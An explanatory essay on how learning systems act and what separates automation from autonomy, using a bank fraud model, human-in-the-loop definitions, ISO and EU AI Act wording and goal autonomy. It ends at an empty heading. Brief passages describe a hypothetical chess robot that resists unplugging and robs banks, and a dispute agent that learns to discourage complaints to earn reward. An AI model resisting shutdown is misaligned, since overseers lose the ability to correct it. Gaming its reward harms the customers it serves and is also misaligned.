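# Autonomous Action by Learning Systems and How It Differs from Automation

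## How a learning system gets from data to an effect in the world

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data rather than from rules that people wrote. Spam filters, fraud detectors, the software of self-driving cars and the language models behind AI assistants are all learning systems. Many only compute something for a person to read, such as a score or a draft. Others are connected to brakes, bank accounts or mail servers, and their output takes effect without anyone checking it first. People tend to call such a system autonomous, or sometimes merely automated. An automated system carries out a process by rules fixed beforehand, without a person at each step. An autonomous system chooses its own course of action to some degree, though engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about what it must choose to count as autonomous.

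### From input to effect

Engineers usually picture an acting machine as something that senses, computes and acts. *A definition of AI* (2018), by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, illustrates this with a floor-cleaning machine. A camera takes a picture of the floor. A reasoning module classifies the floor as clean or dirty and selects an action, and a signal then switches on a vacuum cleaner. The cleaning changes the floor, so the next picture will be different and the cycle starts again. The part that carries out the action, called the actuator, can be another piece of software instead of a motor or an arm.

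Roboticists call the same cycle see-think-act. Real machines rarely run it as a single sequence. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose planner revises the route about ten times a second while the flight controller corrects the motors about two hundred times a second, too often for a person to approve each correction.

For most purposes, the cycle can be described as a chain of input, trained model, output, execution and effect. The output is what the system computes, before anyone or anything acts on it. In the floor cleaner, the output is the signal to start, execution is the vacuum cleaner starting, and the effect is a clean floor. The point of execution is the last step in the chain at which a person or a program could still stop the output from taking effect. In the floor cleaner, that might be a relay between the computer and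 the motor. Studying the picture classifier alone would not reveal whether anyone controls that relay.

### Rules people write and rules fitted to data

Card fraud is a convenient place to compare the two kinds of rule because banks run them side by side. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes a system in which investigators write some of the checks as if-then statements. One example is "IF internet transactions AND unsecured website THEN deny the transaction". Another gives a fraud score of 0.95 to any payment made less than an hour after a payment on a different continent. Rules like these catch only the kinds of fraud that an investigator has already noticed.

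Another layer of the same system holds a trained model. The model learns from past transactions labeled "genuine" or "fraudulent" to estimate how likely a new transaction is to be fraud. It uses many features at once, such as the cardholder's average spending, the number of payments that day, and the place of the last purchase.

The mathematics is short. Write *x* for the description of a transaction, *y* for its label (1 for fraud, 0 for genuine) and *f*(*x*; *θ*) for the model's score, where *θ* stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model, its parameters. Training is a search for the parameters that make the scores disagree as little as possible with the labels of *n* past transactions:

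*θ*\* = the *θ* that minimises (1/*n*) Σ *L*( *f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*), *yᵢ* )

Here *L* is some measure of disagreement. People choose the form of *f*, the measure *L* and the examples, but nobody writes the resulting rule. The disagreement normally stays above zero. The High-Level Expert Group on AI noted that every machine-learning method has some percentage of error, usually small.

A rule is learned if it depends on the training data, whether or not people can read it. Learned rules are often inscrutable, and the investigators in the Fraud Detection Handbook can neither interpret their trained model nor edit it by hand. But the first model in the handbook's *Real-world data* is a decision tree of depth two, which amounts to two yes-or-no questions in a row and is easy to write down. Training it on real payments produced different fraud rules from training it on simulated ones. Clever behaviour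 does not prove that a system has learned. Engineers gave the chess computer Deep Blue the rules of the game, and the OECD's *What is AI?* explains that the computer's good moves came largely from calculating ahead.

Training and use are separate phases. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, call them the "building" and "use" phases, and list fraud detection from labelled transactions as a standard case of learning in the building phase. A system may also keep learning during use, which is called adaptiveness, but the Act does not require this. If a bank's fraud-detection model does not adapt, it gives transactions with the same features the same score in March and in June, unless someone retrains it in between.

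So several parties have a hand in the chain, at different times.

| Link | At the bank | Who sets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Amount, place and time of a payment, with the card's recent history | The customer, by paying; the designer, by picking the features |
| Trained model | The formula that turns features into a score | The designer, for its form and training objective; the labelled data, for its parameters |
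| Output | A score between 0 and 1 | Model and input together |
| Execution | A clerk's click, or a program that freezes accounts above a threshold | The operator, here the bank |
| Effect | The customer's card stops working | The bank's payment systems, and whatever the customer was trying to buy |

The division is less clean than it looks in the table. The European Commission distinguishes a system's objective, which is internal to the system, from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends. The fraud model's objective is to match the labels, while the bank wants to reduce losses without angering too many customers. The model's score does not measure the gap between these goals. Objectives can also come from the training data, and the OECD observes that an engineer may not know which ones the data contain. If investigators were too quick to mark foreign payments as fraud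 for years, a model fitted to their labels will be too quick as well, even though no one asked for that.

### Learned policies

The fraud model produces an estimate, but other models are trained to choose what to do next. Machine learning researchers call the rule such a model uses to choose a policy. A policy *π* maps an observation *o* to an action *a*, so that *a* = *π*(*o*), and a learned policy is one produced by training. The European Commission gives the example of a robot arm that learns to grasp objects by trial and error. A reward signal rates the attempts, and training shifts the policy towards movements that earn more reward, without anyone supplying the correct movements. Gammelli and colleagues describe some recent robots in which a single model maps camera images more or less directly to actions, whereas older designs had separate parts for perception, planning and control.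 In an AI agent built on a language model, the policy maps everything in the conversation so far to the next step, which may be a sentence or a command to another program.

The technical sense of "policy" is separate from the ordinary sense, a rule that a government or firm adopts, but one program can involve both. Suppose the bank's managers adopt a written fraud policy under which any account with a score of 0.9 or more must be frozen. A programmer puts that threshold into code and joins it to the model. The combined program now maps transactions to "freeze" or "leave alone", so it is also a policy in the technical sense. Because the model was fitted to data but the managers chose the threshold, it is more useful to ask which parts of the mapping were learned and which were written by people than to ask whether the bank "uses a learned policy".

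"Action" is also ambiguous. In machine learning, an action is any output of the policy, so a steering angle computed in a simulator counts even though there is no car. In the everyday sense, the system hasn't acted until a car's wheels turn.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate about oversight uses three phrases to describe a person's place in the cycle of sensing, computing and acting. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gave influential definitions of these phrases. A human is *in the loop* if the weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human is *on the loop* if the weapon can do both by itself under the supervision of an operator who can override it. A human is *out of the loop* if the weapon can do both without any human input or interaction. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli,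 2026), a law article about military AI, still relies on these definitions. Human Rights Watch treated the boundaries as flexible and counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision was so limited that the human might as well have been absent.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial image, which is vague about what the person contributes, with a causal test. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its outputs by default but the person can step in to prevent, change or override them. A freeze that waits for a clerk's approval therefore has a human in the loop, while a freeze that goes ahead unless the clerk objects within ten minutes has a human on the loop, even if the clerk sees the same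 score on the same screen. If the clerk is away, the first design freezes nothing and the second freezes everything above the threshold.

This seems the most usable version of the distinction, but it needs two cautions from Baum and Laux. First, a person's position depends on the process in question. In their example, a car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes, pick its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brake in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Second, a person can be in the loop without overseeing anything, as when someone has to click "approve" for every decision and does so without judgement.

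The term "human in the loop" is used even more loosely outside the weapons debate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three sources: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human responses are used for further training. An investigator at the bank can fill more than one of these roles in a single phone call. In the Fraud Detection Handbook's system, investigators call the cardholder about a suspicious payment, mark it "genuine" or "fraudulent", and return the label to the system.

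*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes reversing "human in the loop" to "AI in the loop" for arrangements where the person decides and the machine advises. Automation researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe operators who have lost track of what the system is doing because they have had so little to do. A clerk can be in the loop by Baum and Laux's test and out of it in this second sense at the same time.

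### One fraud model in three arrangements

For example, a bank might use a trained fraud model of the kind described above. Someone uses a customer's card to buy a television in a city the customer has never visited, and the model gives the payment a score of 0.97.

In the first arrangement, the score appears on a clerk's screen and has no effect unless the clerk acts. The clerk looks at the account, perhaps rings the customer, and either freezes the account or leaves it alone.

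In the second design, the bank has connected the model to its account system, and a short program freezes any account whose score reaches 0.9. The customer finds out at the till. A clerk may review the day's freezes the next morning and lift the mistaken ones, but by then they have already affected customers. Real banks mix these two designs. Nets and KPMG's *Fighting Fraud with a Model of Models* (2020) describes a decision engine that either declines a flagged payment or lets it through and alerts a team who review it by hand.

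In the third, the fraud model is one tool of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's information and media regulator, IMDA, describes such an agent as a language model with instructions, memory, and tools that let it, for example, update a database or make a payment, plus controls that limit all this. The bank's agent has instructions to limit losses from fraud. It calls the fraud model, gets back 0.97, and can then freeze the account, write to the customer and move her balance somewhere safer, in whatever order its own policy produces. The bank might require a clerk to approve transfers above a certain sum, or only audit the agent's log afterwards; IMDA lists both options. Supervising the agent is harder than reading one score because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, agents generate intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully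 review them.

The fraud model has the same parameters in all three cases and gives the same payment the same score of 0.97. The cases differ in who or what receives the score, which other programs it can trigger, and where someone could still intervene. The third case is a less clean comparison because the language model is a second learning system, and a freeze or a transfer may depend more on that model's policy than on the fraud score.

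One of the three questions the bank example leaves open is what autonomy is. The program in the second arrangement acts without anyone's approval, but it applies a threshold as rigidly as a thermostat. The agent in the third chooses its own steps, though it may still have to wait for a clerk.

Sources also differ on when an output becomes an action. In the textbook chapter *What is Artificial Intelligence?* on artint.info, Poole and Mackworth define an agent as anything that acts in an environment, and they allow that its action may be to give advice to a human. By that definition, the 0.97 on the clerk's screen would already be an action. The European Commission says a recommendation becomes a decision once it is applied automatically, which suggests that the output becomes an action in the second arrangement instead.

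The form of an action affects how fast it happens and how far anyone can undo it. Freezing an account, sending an email and transferring money differ in both respects, and a car braking on a motorway differs from all three.

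## Automated, autonomic and autonomous: where the lines are drawn

Whether the bank's threshold program or its AI agent counts as autonomous depends on the definition, and most definitions in engineering, law and philosophy rest on one or more of four tests:

- the intervention test: no human intervenes while the system runs;
- the specification test: nobody fully specified the course of action beforehand;
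- the prediction test: nobody can predict the behaviour in detail;
- the goal test: the system sets its own goals, or the laws it acts on.

### No human intervenes

Recent writing on AI agents mostly relies on the intervention test. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent "to operate without user involvement". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives nearly the same definition and credits it to the OECD. In a draft lexicon for aviation, the British standards body BSI (2024) treats autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control.

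If this is what autonomy means, it isn't a property of the machine alone. The University of Queensland's law school accepts that nobody can define an autonomous system by its technical features, because autonomy depends on what the human does and can differ from one function to the next. A simple autopilot that holds course and altitude has autonomy in flight, while a more sophisticated one that plots a route around obstacles also has it in navigation. By the same reasoning, the bank's threshold program is autonomous in freezing accounts, and the bank could end that autonomy without changing the fraud model by requiring a clerk to confirm each freeze.

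Operating without human intervention is too broad a test of autonomy. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, points out that fire alarms and airbags have worked without human control for decades. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), even uses this test to define *automated*, a term it applies to a process or system that "under specified conditions" "functions without human intervention". So what researchers on AI agents call autonomy is more or less what the standard calls automation.

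### The course of action is open

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, look for a stricter test of autonomy than whether a system runs without human intervention. Their counterexample to that test is a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers. No human interferes with it, but its designer decided every step when writing the code.

Johnson and Verdicchio compare it with a trading program that connects to a server and buys shares in the company that best meets criteria fixed by its designers. Sometimes two companies tie. One version of the program then prompts its user to choose between them. Another version breaks the tie itself by taking the first company in alphabetical order, the oldest company, or one chosen at random. In both versions, the course of action is determined only at run time, because it depends on data from the server. The first version is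 less autonomous because its course of action also depends on a human decision. They conclude that an artefact is autonomous when conditions in its environment determine its course of action at run time, without human intervention.

Autonomy comes in degrees. A garden watering device with a humidity sensor is more autonomous than one that runs at fixed hours, because its owner doesn't have to switch it off after heavy rain. A wheeled robot that checks all the gardens in the area is more autonomous still.

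Hager, Rus and colleagues (2015) define autonomy more strictly in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*. They describe automation as carrying out a process by rules that people fixed in advance for every input they anticipated. Engineers can usually test it against all of those inputs or a representative set. An autonomous system reaches a given goal in situations for which nobody has written, or could write, explicit rules. Their examples include a car that parks itself within the traffic laws and a machine that builds walls from many different materials.

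The two versions of the specification test give different results for the humidity sensor. Johnson and Verdicchio count it as a gain in autonomy, because the weather now determines when the water runs. By Hager and colleagues' standard the device is still automation, because someone wrote down what it does at each humidity reading. The same is true of the alphabetical tie-break. A course of action is open on the loose reading if the environment determines which written rule applies, but on the strict reading only if no written rule covers the situation.

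*What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives a formal definition that suits AI agents well. An agent is autonomous with respect to a task *T* if it can translate the request to perform *T* into a sequence of actions ⟨*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *aₖ*⟩ that fulfils the request, without the user's intervention. The condition that the sequence must succeed is odd, though, because an agent that plans badly has still made a plan, and its failure seems to show a lack of competence rather than autonomy.

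### The behaviour is hard to predict

Unpredictability often follows from the specification test. bidt observes that when nobody can program a system's behaviour for each situation, even its developers cannot always predict it. Some people go further and treat surprising behaviour as the mark of autonomy.

Johnson and Verdicchio give good reasons not to. They trace unpredictability to several kinds of ignorance. The owners of the garden robot cannot say where it is because they haven't been watching it. Someone who doesn't know the stock market cannot foresee what the trading program will buy. If the program breaks ties with a pseudo-random number, even its designer would need to know the millisecond at which it started to predict its choice. If it instead uses a light sensor behind a half-mirror, no one can predict the result, because quantum mechanics governs the path of a single photon.

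That last change makes the program as unpredictable as possible, but it doesn't seem to give the program any more autonomy than the alphabetical version had. The prediction test mostly measures what an observer knows. A system that is unpredictable in one respect can also be predictable in others. The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can't foresee its path but can be sure that it won't climb the walls.

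Johnson and Verdicchio stress that designers limit what a machine can do, even one that learns, by choosing its sensors and motors. Microsoft's Twitter bot picked up racial slurs from users, but it did not learn to use internet banking. The argument is sound for a robot vacuum cleaner but weaker for an AI agent that can browse the web and run code it has written itself, because choosing those tools does very little to limit what the agent can do.

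### The system gives itself goals or laws

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) traces the word to the self-determination of city-states. Immanuel Kant made autonomy a property of persons. Johnson and Verdicchio summarise the contrast he drew in 1785: leaves turn towards the sun according to laws of nature, while a person who chooses to keep a promise acts according to a conception of law. Only beings that can act in this second way can be expected to obey rules, or blamed for breaking them. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (Spiegel, 2024) describes how philosophers in this tradition reserve "autonomous" for beings that can prescribe the laws of their own actions, whereas an automaton follows movements that someone else programmed. Spiegel herself thinks the boundary is fluid, since learning algorithms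 work far more independently of their programmers than a coffee machine does.

Engineers rarely use "autonomous" in a sense as demanding as Kant's, but ISO/IEC comes close. The standard defines an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal, or the domain it is meant for, without anyone outside the system stepping in, controlling it or overseeing it. The opposite is heteronomy, operation under such outside constraint. But the standard requires a capacity to change goals, whereas Kant was concerned with who authors the law. A person who resolves to keep promises and always does is autonomous in Kant's sense without modifying anything. It is also possible to fit the standard's wording without being autonomous in Kant's sense, as a program that changed its goal at random would.

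The definition also fits poorly with others in the same document. ISO/IEC defines an AI system as one that generates outputs for "human-defined objectives", calls an AI agent an "automated" entity, and notes that AI systems operate with varying levels of *automation*. Under a strict reading of this vocabulary, hardly any existing AI would count as autonomous. bidt notes that the definition contradicts several other definitions in which the goal is given. The German engineering academy acatech calls a system autonomous only if it can reach a *predetermined* goal independently, and the US standards institute NIST refers to goals that human operators assign.

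*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) reads the standard differently, quoting it as an example of defining autonomy by the absence of human oversight. That reading omits the part of the definition about modifying a goal. A thermostat in an empty house has no oversight, but it cannot change its goal from heating to something else. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) includes both parts, reserving "fully autonomous" for AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human overseeing it.

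### Autonomic systems

"Autonomic" is a separate term from "autonomous". IBM borrowed it in the early 2000s from the autonomic nervous system, which keeps the heart beating without conscious attention, to describe computer systems that would manage themselves. IBM wanted such systems because running large installations by hand had become complicated and expensive. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2024) lists four aims from that programme, among them self-configuration, in which a system adjusts its own settings to meet agreed objectives, and self-optimisation, in which it keeps seeking better performance or lower cost.

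An autonomic system has two parts. The managed part does the ordinary work, and the managing part watches and adjusts it, as *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) explains. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) credits Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess with proposing the managing part, which they called the autonomic manager. The manager runs a loop of four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that all draw on a shared store of knowledge. Engineers abbreviate this loop to MAPE-K.

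Suppose the bank's engineers want 99 per cent of payment requests answered within half a second, and they give that target to an autonomic manager. In the monitoring step, the manager collects response times, logs and traffic figures from the servers and filters them. In the analysis step, it compares them with the target and finds that only 94 per cent of requests have met it since six o'clock. In the planning step, it lists changes in order: start two more servers, check that they respond, then send them a third of the traffic. In the execution step, it issues those instructions without interrupting service. The knowledge store holds what every step needs, such as which servers exist, how much each can carry, and what the target is. *A Domain Driven Design Based Reference Architecture for IoT Systems Engineering* (2026) describes the steps this way, with the analysis always run against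 objectives and service agreements that come from outside the loop.

So the manager decides how to keep the system on target, and people decide what the target is. That puts it between a system that merely follows a procedure and one that chooses its own ends. But the three terms don't form a single scale, because "autonomic" describes what the system acts on, namely itself, and not how freely it acts. According to *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, early autonomic systems often worked from rules and policies that people had defined beforehand. By Hager and colleagues' standard, a manager is automated if its planning step only looks up a rule such as "when slow, add two servers", and autonomous if it composes a sequence of actions that nobody wrote.

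Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, fits self-management into a broader scheme in which autonomy combines five functions: perception, reflection (building a model of the surroundings), goal management (choosing the most suitable goal), planning, and self-adaptation. A system counts as autonomous if it performs at least one of these functions, and as fully autonomous if it performs all five without human help. An autonomic manager that plans would count as autonomous, even though engineers set its target.

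### Five cases

The tests are easiest to compare on the same machines.

- A thermostat switches the heating on at one temperature and off at another.
- An aircraft autopilot holds course and altitude.
- A car factory starts when a person presses a button, and from then on robots do everything. One day a part is missing. Instead of halting, the robots make a substitute out of other parts, and the finished car runs but differs from the blueprint. The example comes from Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, who stipulates that the robots learned to adapt and that a conventional algorithm would have stopped.
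- A chess engine of the classical kind searches ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches by a formula that people wrote.
- An AI agent with access to email and a browser receives one sentence from its user: "Get my deposit back from the landlord."

| Case | No human intervenes | Course not fully specified | Not predictable in detail | Own goals or laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
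| Thermostat | Yes | Loose reading: slightly. Strict reading: no | No, for anyone who knows the room temperature | No |
| Autopilot | Yes, in holding course and altitude | Loose reading: somewhat. Strict reading: no | No, for anyone who knows the flight conditions | No |
| Car factory | Yes, after the start | Yes | Yes | No, if the goal is "a car"; arguably yes, if it is "this car" |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, if only a rule for each position would count as specifying it | Only by running the same search | No |
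| AI agent | Depends on which steps need approval | Yes | Yes | Sub-goals only |

Sifakis classes the thermostat as automated, not autonomous, because its goals are fixed, a simple two-state controller makes all its decisions, and its input needs no interpretation. Calderonio applies Johnson and Verdicchio's definition to the factory and finds it autonomous. The other verdicts come from applying the wording of each test to the case.

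Sources disagree most clearly about the autopilot. The University of Queensland's law school describes it as autonomous in flight, while Hager and colleagues use it as their standard example of automation. Both could agree on every fact about the aircraft, including that nobody is touching the controls and that a rule exists for each situation. Calling both of these facts "autonomy" hides their different uses. An airline needs the first to know who is flying at a given moment, and an engineer needs the second to know whether testing can cover everything the autopilot might do.

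The test is useful only if "specified" means that someone wrote a rule for the situation, and not just a procedure for finding a response. Programmers wrote every line of a classical chess engine, and with the same settings it will normally play the same move from the same position, but nobody wrote down the move. Sifakis places a chess-playing robot beyond simple automation because it has no controller that someone worked out in advance, and it chooses among strategies according to the board. If a move counted as specified because it follows from the search procedure, no system would pass the test. Even an AI agent built on a language model would be fully specified, because its output follows from its parameters, its input and some random numbers.

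The goal test gives no clear answer for the factory. If the factory's goal was to build a car, the robots pursued it by unusual means, but if the goal was to build a car to this blueprint, they replaced it with another. Nothing about the robots determines which description is right. The ISO/IEC definition has the same problem, because it depends on being able to say what a system's goal was before the system modified it.

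The intervention test gives the wrong result for the AI agent. Suppose the user must approve every email before it goes out. The agent still finds the lease, works out that the landlord has missed a legal deadline, drafts a letter that cites the deadline and plans a complaint in case the letter fails. By the intervention test, this agent is barely autonomous, while a program that adds up figures in the background all night is highly autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* accepts this result and uses a separate word, "agency", for what an agent can do to its surroundings with its tools. That is consistent, but "autonomy" then means only how little the user takes part.

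The strict specification test is the best way to separate the automated from the autonomous. It classifies thermostats and airbags as automated and the factory and the AI agent as autonomous, and it doesn't require self-government in Kant's sense. Its weakness is that an outsider often can't apply it. If a programmer had written "if the left bracket is missing, cut one from the spare panel", the factory robots would be following automation when they made the substitute part, but someone watching them couldn't tell whether that line was in the code.

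### How EU law uses the word

The EU's AI Act includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system, which must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission interprets this phrase in terms of human involvement, so the Act uses a form of the intervention test. The guidelines describe a range from systems that people operate entirely by hand to systems that need no human at all. This form of the test is very weak, because it excludes only systems designed to run solely under full manual control.

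A system can therefore qualify even if a person supplies every input. It has enough independence if it produces an output that no human controlled by hand or "explicitly and exactly specified". One of the Commission's examples is an expert system, a program that applies knowledge written down by specialists. Such a system has some independence of action if it produces a recommendation from the input a person gives it. The Commission adds that this part of the definition concerns how a system interacts with its environment, and doesn't favour machine learning or any other technique.

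Very little software fails such a test. A program that calculates the average of a population survey, for example, produces a number that nobody specified beforehand. Yet the Commission excludes that program from the definition, along with ordinary spreadsheets and databases, because an AI system must also *infer* how to generate its outputs. The Act's recitals exclude systems that rest on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and the guidelines describe what they exclude as processing without any learning, reasoning or modelling. The inference requirement therefore keeps far more rule-following software out of the Act than the autonomy requirement does. A thermostat or a simple autopilot would presumably meet the autonomy requirement but still be excluded because it does not infer how to generate its outputs.

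The two tests are partly linked, since the Commission also states that a system's autonomy comes from its capacity to infer. One could therefore argue that a program that infers nothing has no autonomy. But apart from the general class of fully manual systems, the guidelines never exclude an example for lack of autonomy alone.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a system can infer without learning from data. Early medical expert systems count as AI, although people wrote their knowledge in by hand. The chess engine does not count if it uses minimax, the standard method of searching for the move that leaves the opponent's best reply least damaging. The Commission treats it as a "classical heuristic". The principle is hard to see, since both programs apply human-written knowledge to situations their authors never considered, and the Commission itself lists search among the techniques that enable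 inference. Sifakis, by contrast, places a chess-playing robot beyond simple automation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the legal question.

### Whose goals?

None of the five machines clearly passes the goal test. To describe what they have instead, it helps to distinguish solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set, from goal autonomy, the freedom to set or change the goal itself. The idea is older than current AI agents. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) reports a distinction between agents that generate goals from their own motivations and agents that are merely independent of others to some degree. Rehak argues that engineers only ever meant solution autonomy. They had worked with conveyor belts and assembly robots, where people fixed both the goals and the means, and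 they used "autonomous" to mean more flexible about the means. He prefers the term "automated driving" to "autonomous driving".

Several authors think that machines cannot have anything more. Bryson, in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, calls the idea of robots that determine their own behaviour "probably a total anthropomorphic myth". Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives the fullest argument, and with some help from Johnson and Verdicchio it runs as follows:

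1. A system has goal autonomy only if it sets at least one goal for itself that is not just a step towards a goal others gave it.
2. People set the highest goals of every artificial system, through its design, its training or their instructions.
3. Whatever goals the system sets for itself are sub-goals, which is to say steps towards those highest goals.
4. Therefore artificial systems have solution autonomy only.

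Johnson and Verdicchio defend the second premise with a regress. A robot may get its goal from another machine, but a person designed that machine or an earlier one in the chain, so the goal always traces back to a human choice. Popa supports the third premise with the example of a program that monitors a patient's mental health. When the signs are ambiguous, the program overestimates the risk of self-harm and urges the patient to seek help. Nobody prescribed that response for that patient, but it makes sense only in light of the designers' broader aim of getting vulnerable people to seek help. Popa contrasts this with animals, whose goals of survival and reproduction do not serve anybody's project. Even artificial organisms that reproduced would do so because researchers had found it cheaper than building each generation from scratch.

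Calderonio draws the more radical conclusion that nothing the factory does is its own action, because it cannot begin until someone presses the start button and cannot refuse once someone has. A person whose alarm clock rings, by contrast, can stay in bed. Calderonio thinks programming the factory to disobey at random wouldn't change this, because the will behind the refusal would be the programmer's.

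One weakness of the argument is that people also owe much of what they want to outside causes, such as their genes, their parents and the place where they grew up. If a goal with outside causes isn't one's own, nobody has goal autonomy. Calderonio answers that people can override an impulse or change their purpose after the stimulus, and perhaps they can. But then autonomy depends on whether the holder of a goal can revise it, not on where the goal came from. Whether a machine could revise its goals depends on how engineers build it, and the fact that those goals trace back to a human designer doesn't rule it out.

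*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous when no one retains authority over its behaviour, regardless of where its goals came from. If *Jₜ* is the mandate in force at time *t*, the condition is *Jₜ* = ∅. The agent may have generated its goals itself, had them built in from the start, or received them from a person who has given up the right to take them back. This explains why an employee with wide discretion is still working for someone. It also implies that the deposit agent is not autonomous while its user can revoke the errand, however many decisions it makes along the way. The definition applies only to things that already count as agents. Without that restriction, a thermostat left running in an abandoned house would qualify.

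The third premise is true of the deposit agent, but having only solution autonomy doesn't guarantee that a system will stay within what its user had in mind. The instruction "Get my deposit back" doesn't specify the tone of the letters, whether to threaten legal action or how much of the user's private life to disclose. The agent settles all of these as sub-goals or means, and they may matter more to the landlord and the user than the deposit does. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the extreme example of a chess robot that resists being unplugged and robs banks to buy chess books, all for the sake of chess. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that such a robot would need arms, weapons and the instructions to use them, and that someone would have had to install those. They are right about a chess robot, but people now routinely give AI agents email, payment tools and the means to run programs.

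Goals that arise in training pose the greatest challenge to the second premise. The European Commission calls an objective implicit if nobody states it and people can only deduce it from a system's behaviour or its underlying assumptions. Such an objective may come from the training data, as with the bank's hasty fraud labels, or from the system's interaction with its environment. Suppose the bank's managers want satisfied customers, so they train an agent to handle disputes and reward it whenever a case closes without a complaint. The agent might learn to pursue the absence of complaints instead, and steer customers away from the complaints form. Nobody at the bank set that goal, and it is not a sub-goal of satisfying customers, because it works against satisfying them.

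Defenders of the argument can answer that people chose the reward, collected the data and put the agent to work. Johnson and Verdicchio call the habit of forgetting such choices "sociotechnical blindness". They discuss a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. They think the designers who gave the dog its legs and the goal of saving battery should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. Calderonio similarly argues that even when behaviour emerges that nobody programmed, the machine still needs a person to start it, so it remains under human control in a way that a grown child is no longer under a parent's control.

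These are good reasons to hold people responsible, but they don't support the premise that people *set* the goal. The bank's staff caused the agent to aim at silence without meaning to, as a parent can cause a child to fear dogs. And being able to refuse to start a system gives people control over whether it runs, not over what it aims at once it is running.

It doesn't follow that the agent has goal autonomy. The goal came from a training process that people ran, and the agent may be unable to change it afterwards, in which case it fails the ISO/IEC test. It also fails Kant's test, because it never adopted the goal as a law for itself. No one chose the goal, whereas solution autonomy and goal autonomy both assume that either a person or the machine did.

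## What learning adds to autonomy

Training can leave a system with a goal that nobody chose, as with the bank's agent that learned to avoid complaints. Many people also call a system more autonomous simply because it learned. This view has a long tradition in AI, but how accurate it is depends on when the learning happens and what it produces.

### Experience and built-in knowledge

*Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), for decades the standard textbook, defines the right action as the one that will make an agent most successful. A designer who tries to build in the right action for every situation will get some wrong, because nobody knows everything about where the agent will work, so the agent should learn. According to the 2010 edition, quoted in *Towards Self-constructive Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's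 prior knowledge "rather than on its own percepts". A percept is what the agent's sensors deliver at a given moment.

By this criterion, autonomy depends on where a system's knowledge came from. A thermostat has almost no autonomy, since an engineer supplied the rule that links temperature to heating. A robot arm that learned to grasp by trial and error has a good deal. The bank's fraud model is harder to place because nobody wrote its formula, but it didn't gather its own experience. Investigators called the cardholders and chose the labels. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In supervised learning, an answer is correct only in the sense that it matches a label people provided, whereas in reinforcement learning the system receives rewards for its own actions and can use them to assess how well it is doing.

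The criterion becomes ambiguous once training stops. Suppose the bank freezes the model's parameters in March, and a new kind of fraud appears in June. The model may keep giving these payments low scores for months, because it no longer learns from what happens at the bank. What it learned earlier now works like built-in knowledge. Another bank could even copy the parameters, and its copy would rely on experience from a bank where it had never run. If the criterion concerns a system's history, the frozen model is as autonomous as it was on the last day of training, but if it concerns what the system can still learn for itself, the model is no more autonomous than a thermostat. Russell and Norvig's reason for wanting autonomy favours the second reading, since a frozen model cannot make up for anything its training got wrong.

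In *Autonomous Industrial Management via Reinforcement Learning*, Espinosa Leal, Westerlund and Chapman (2019) argue that a system running on written rules, or on a neural network trained on historical data, is probably not truly autonomous, because an independent system has to explore unfamiliar environments and improve through interaction.

That seems too strict for AI agents. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that a language model is a fixed function while in use, but an agent built on one can still produce a course of action that did not exist before someone gave it a goal. He contrasts this with a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in the state its engineers asked for. The operator runs without supervision, but a developer specified its corrections beforehand. The agent trying to recover a deposit can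 have frozen weights and still devise a plan for the particular landlord and lease.

Learning does not guarantee autonomy either. A programmer could have written the two yes-or-no questions in the simplest fraud model described earlier, and that version would treat every payment exactly as the trained one does. By Russell and Norvig's criterion, the trained version would still be more autonomous. That difference hardly matters to a manager deciding whether the program may freeze accounts, because she can read both versions. Learning matters much more when it produces behaviour that nobody could have written down.

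### Learning before use and learning during use

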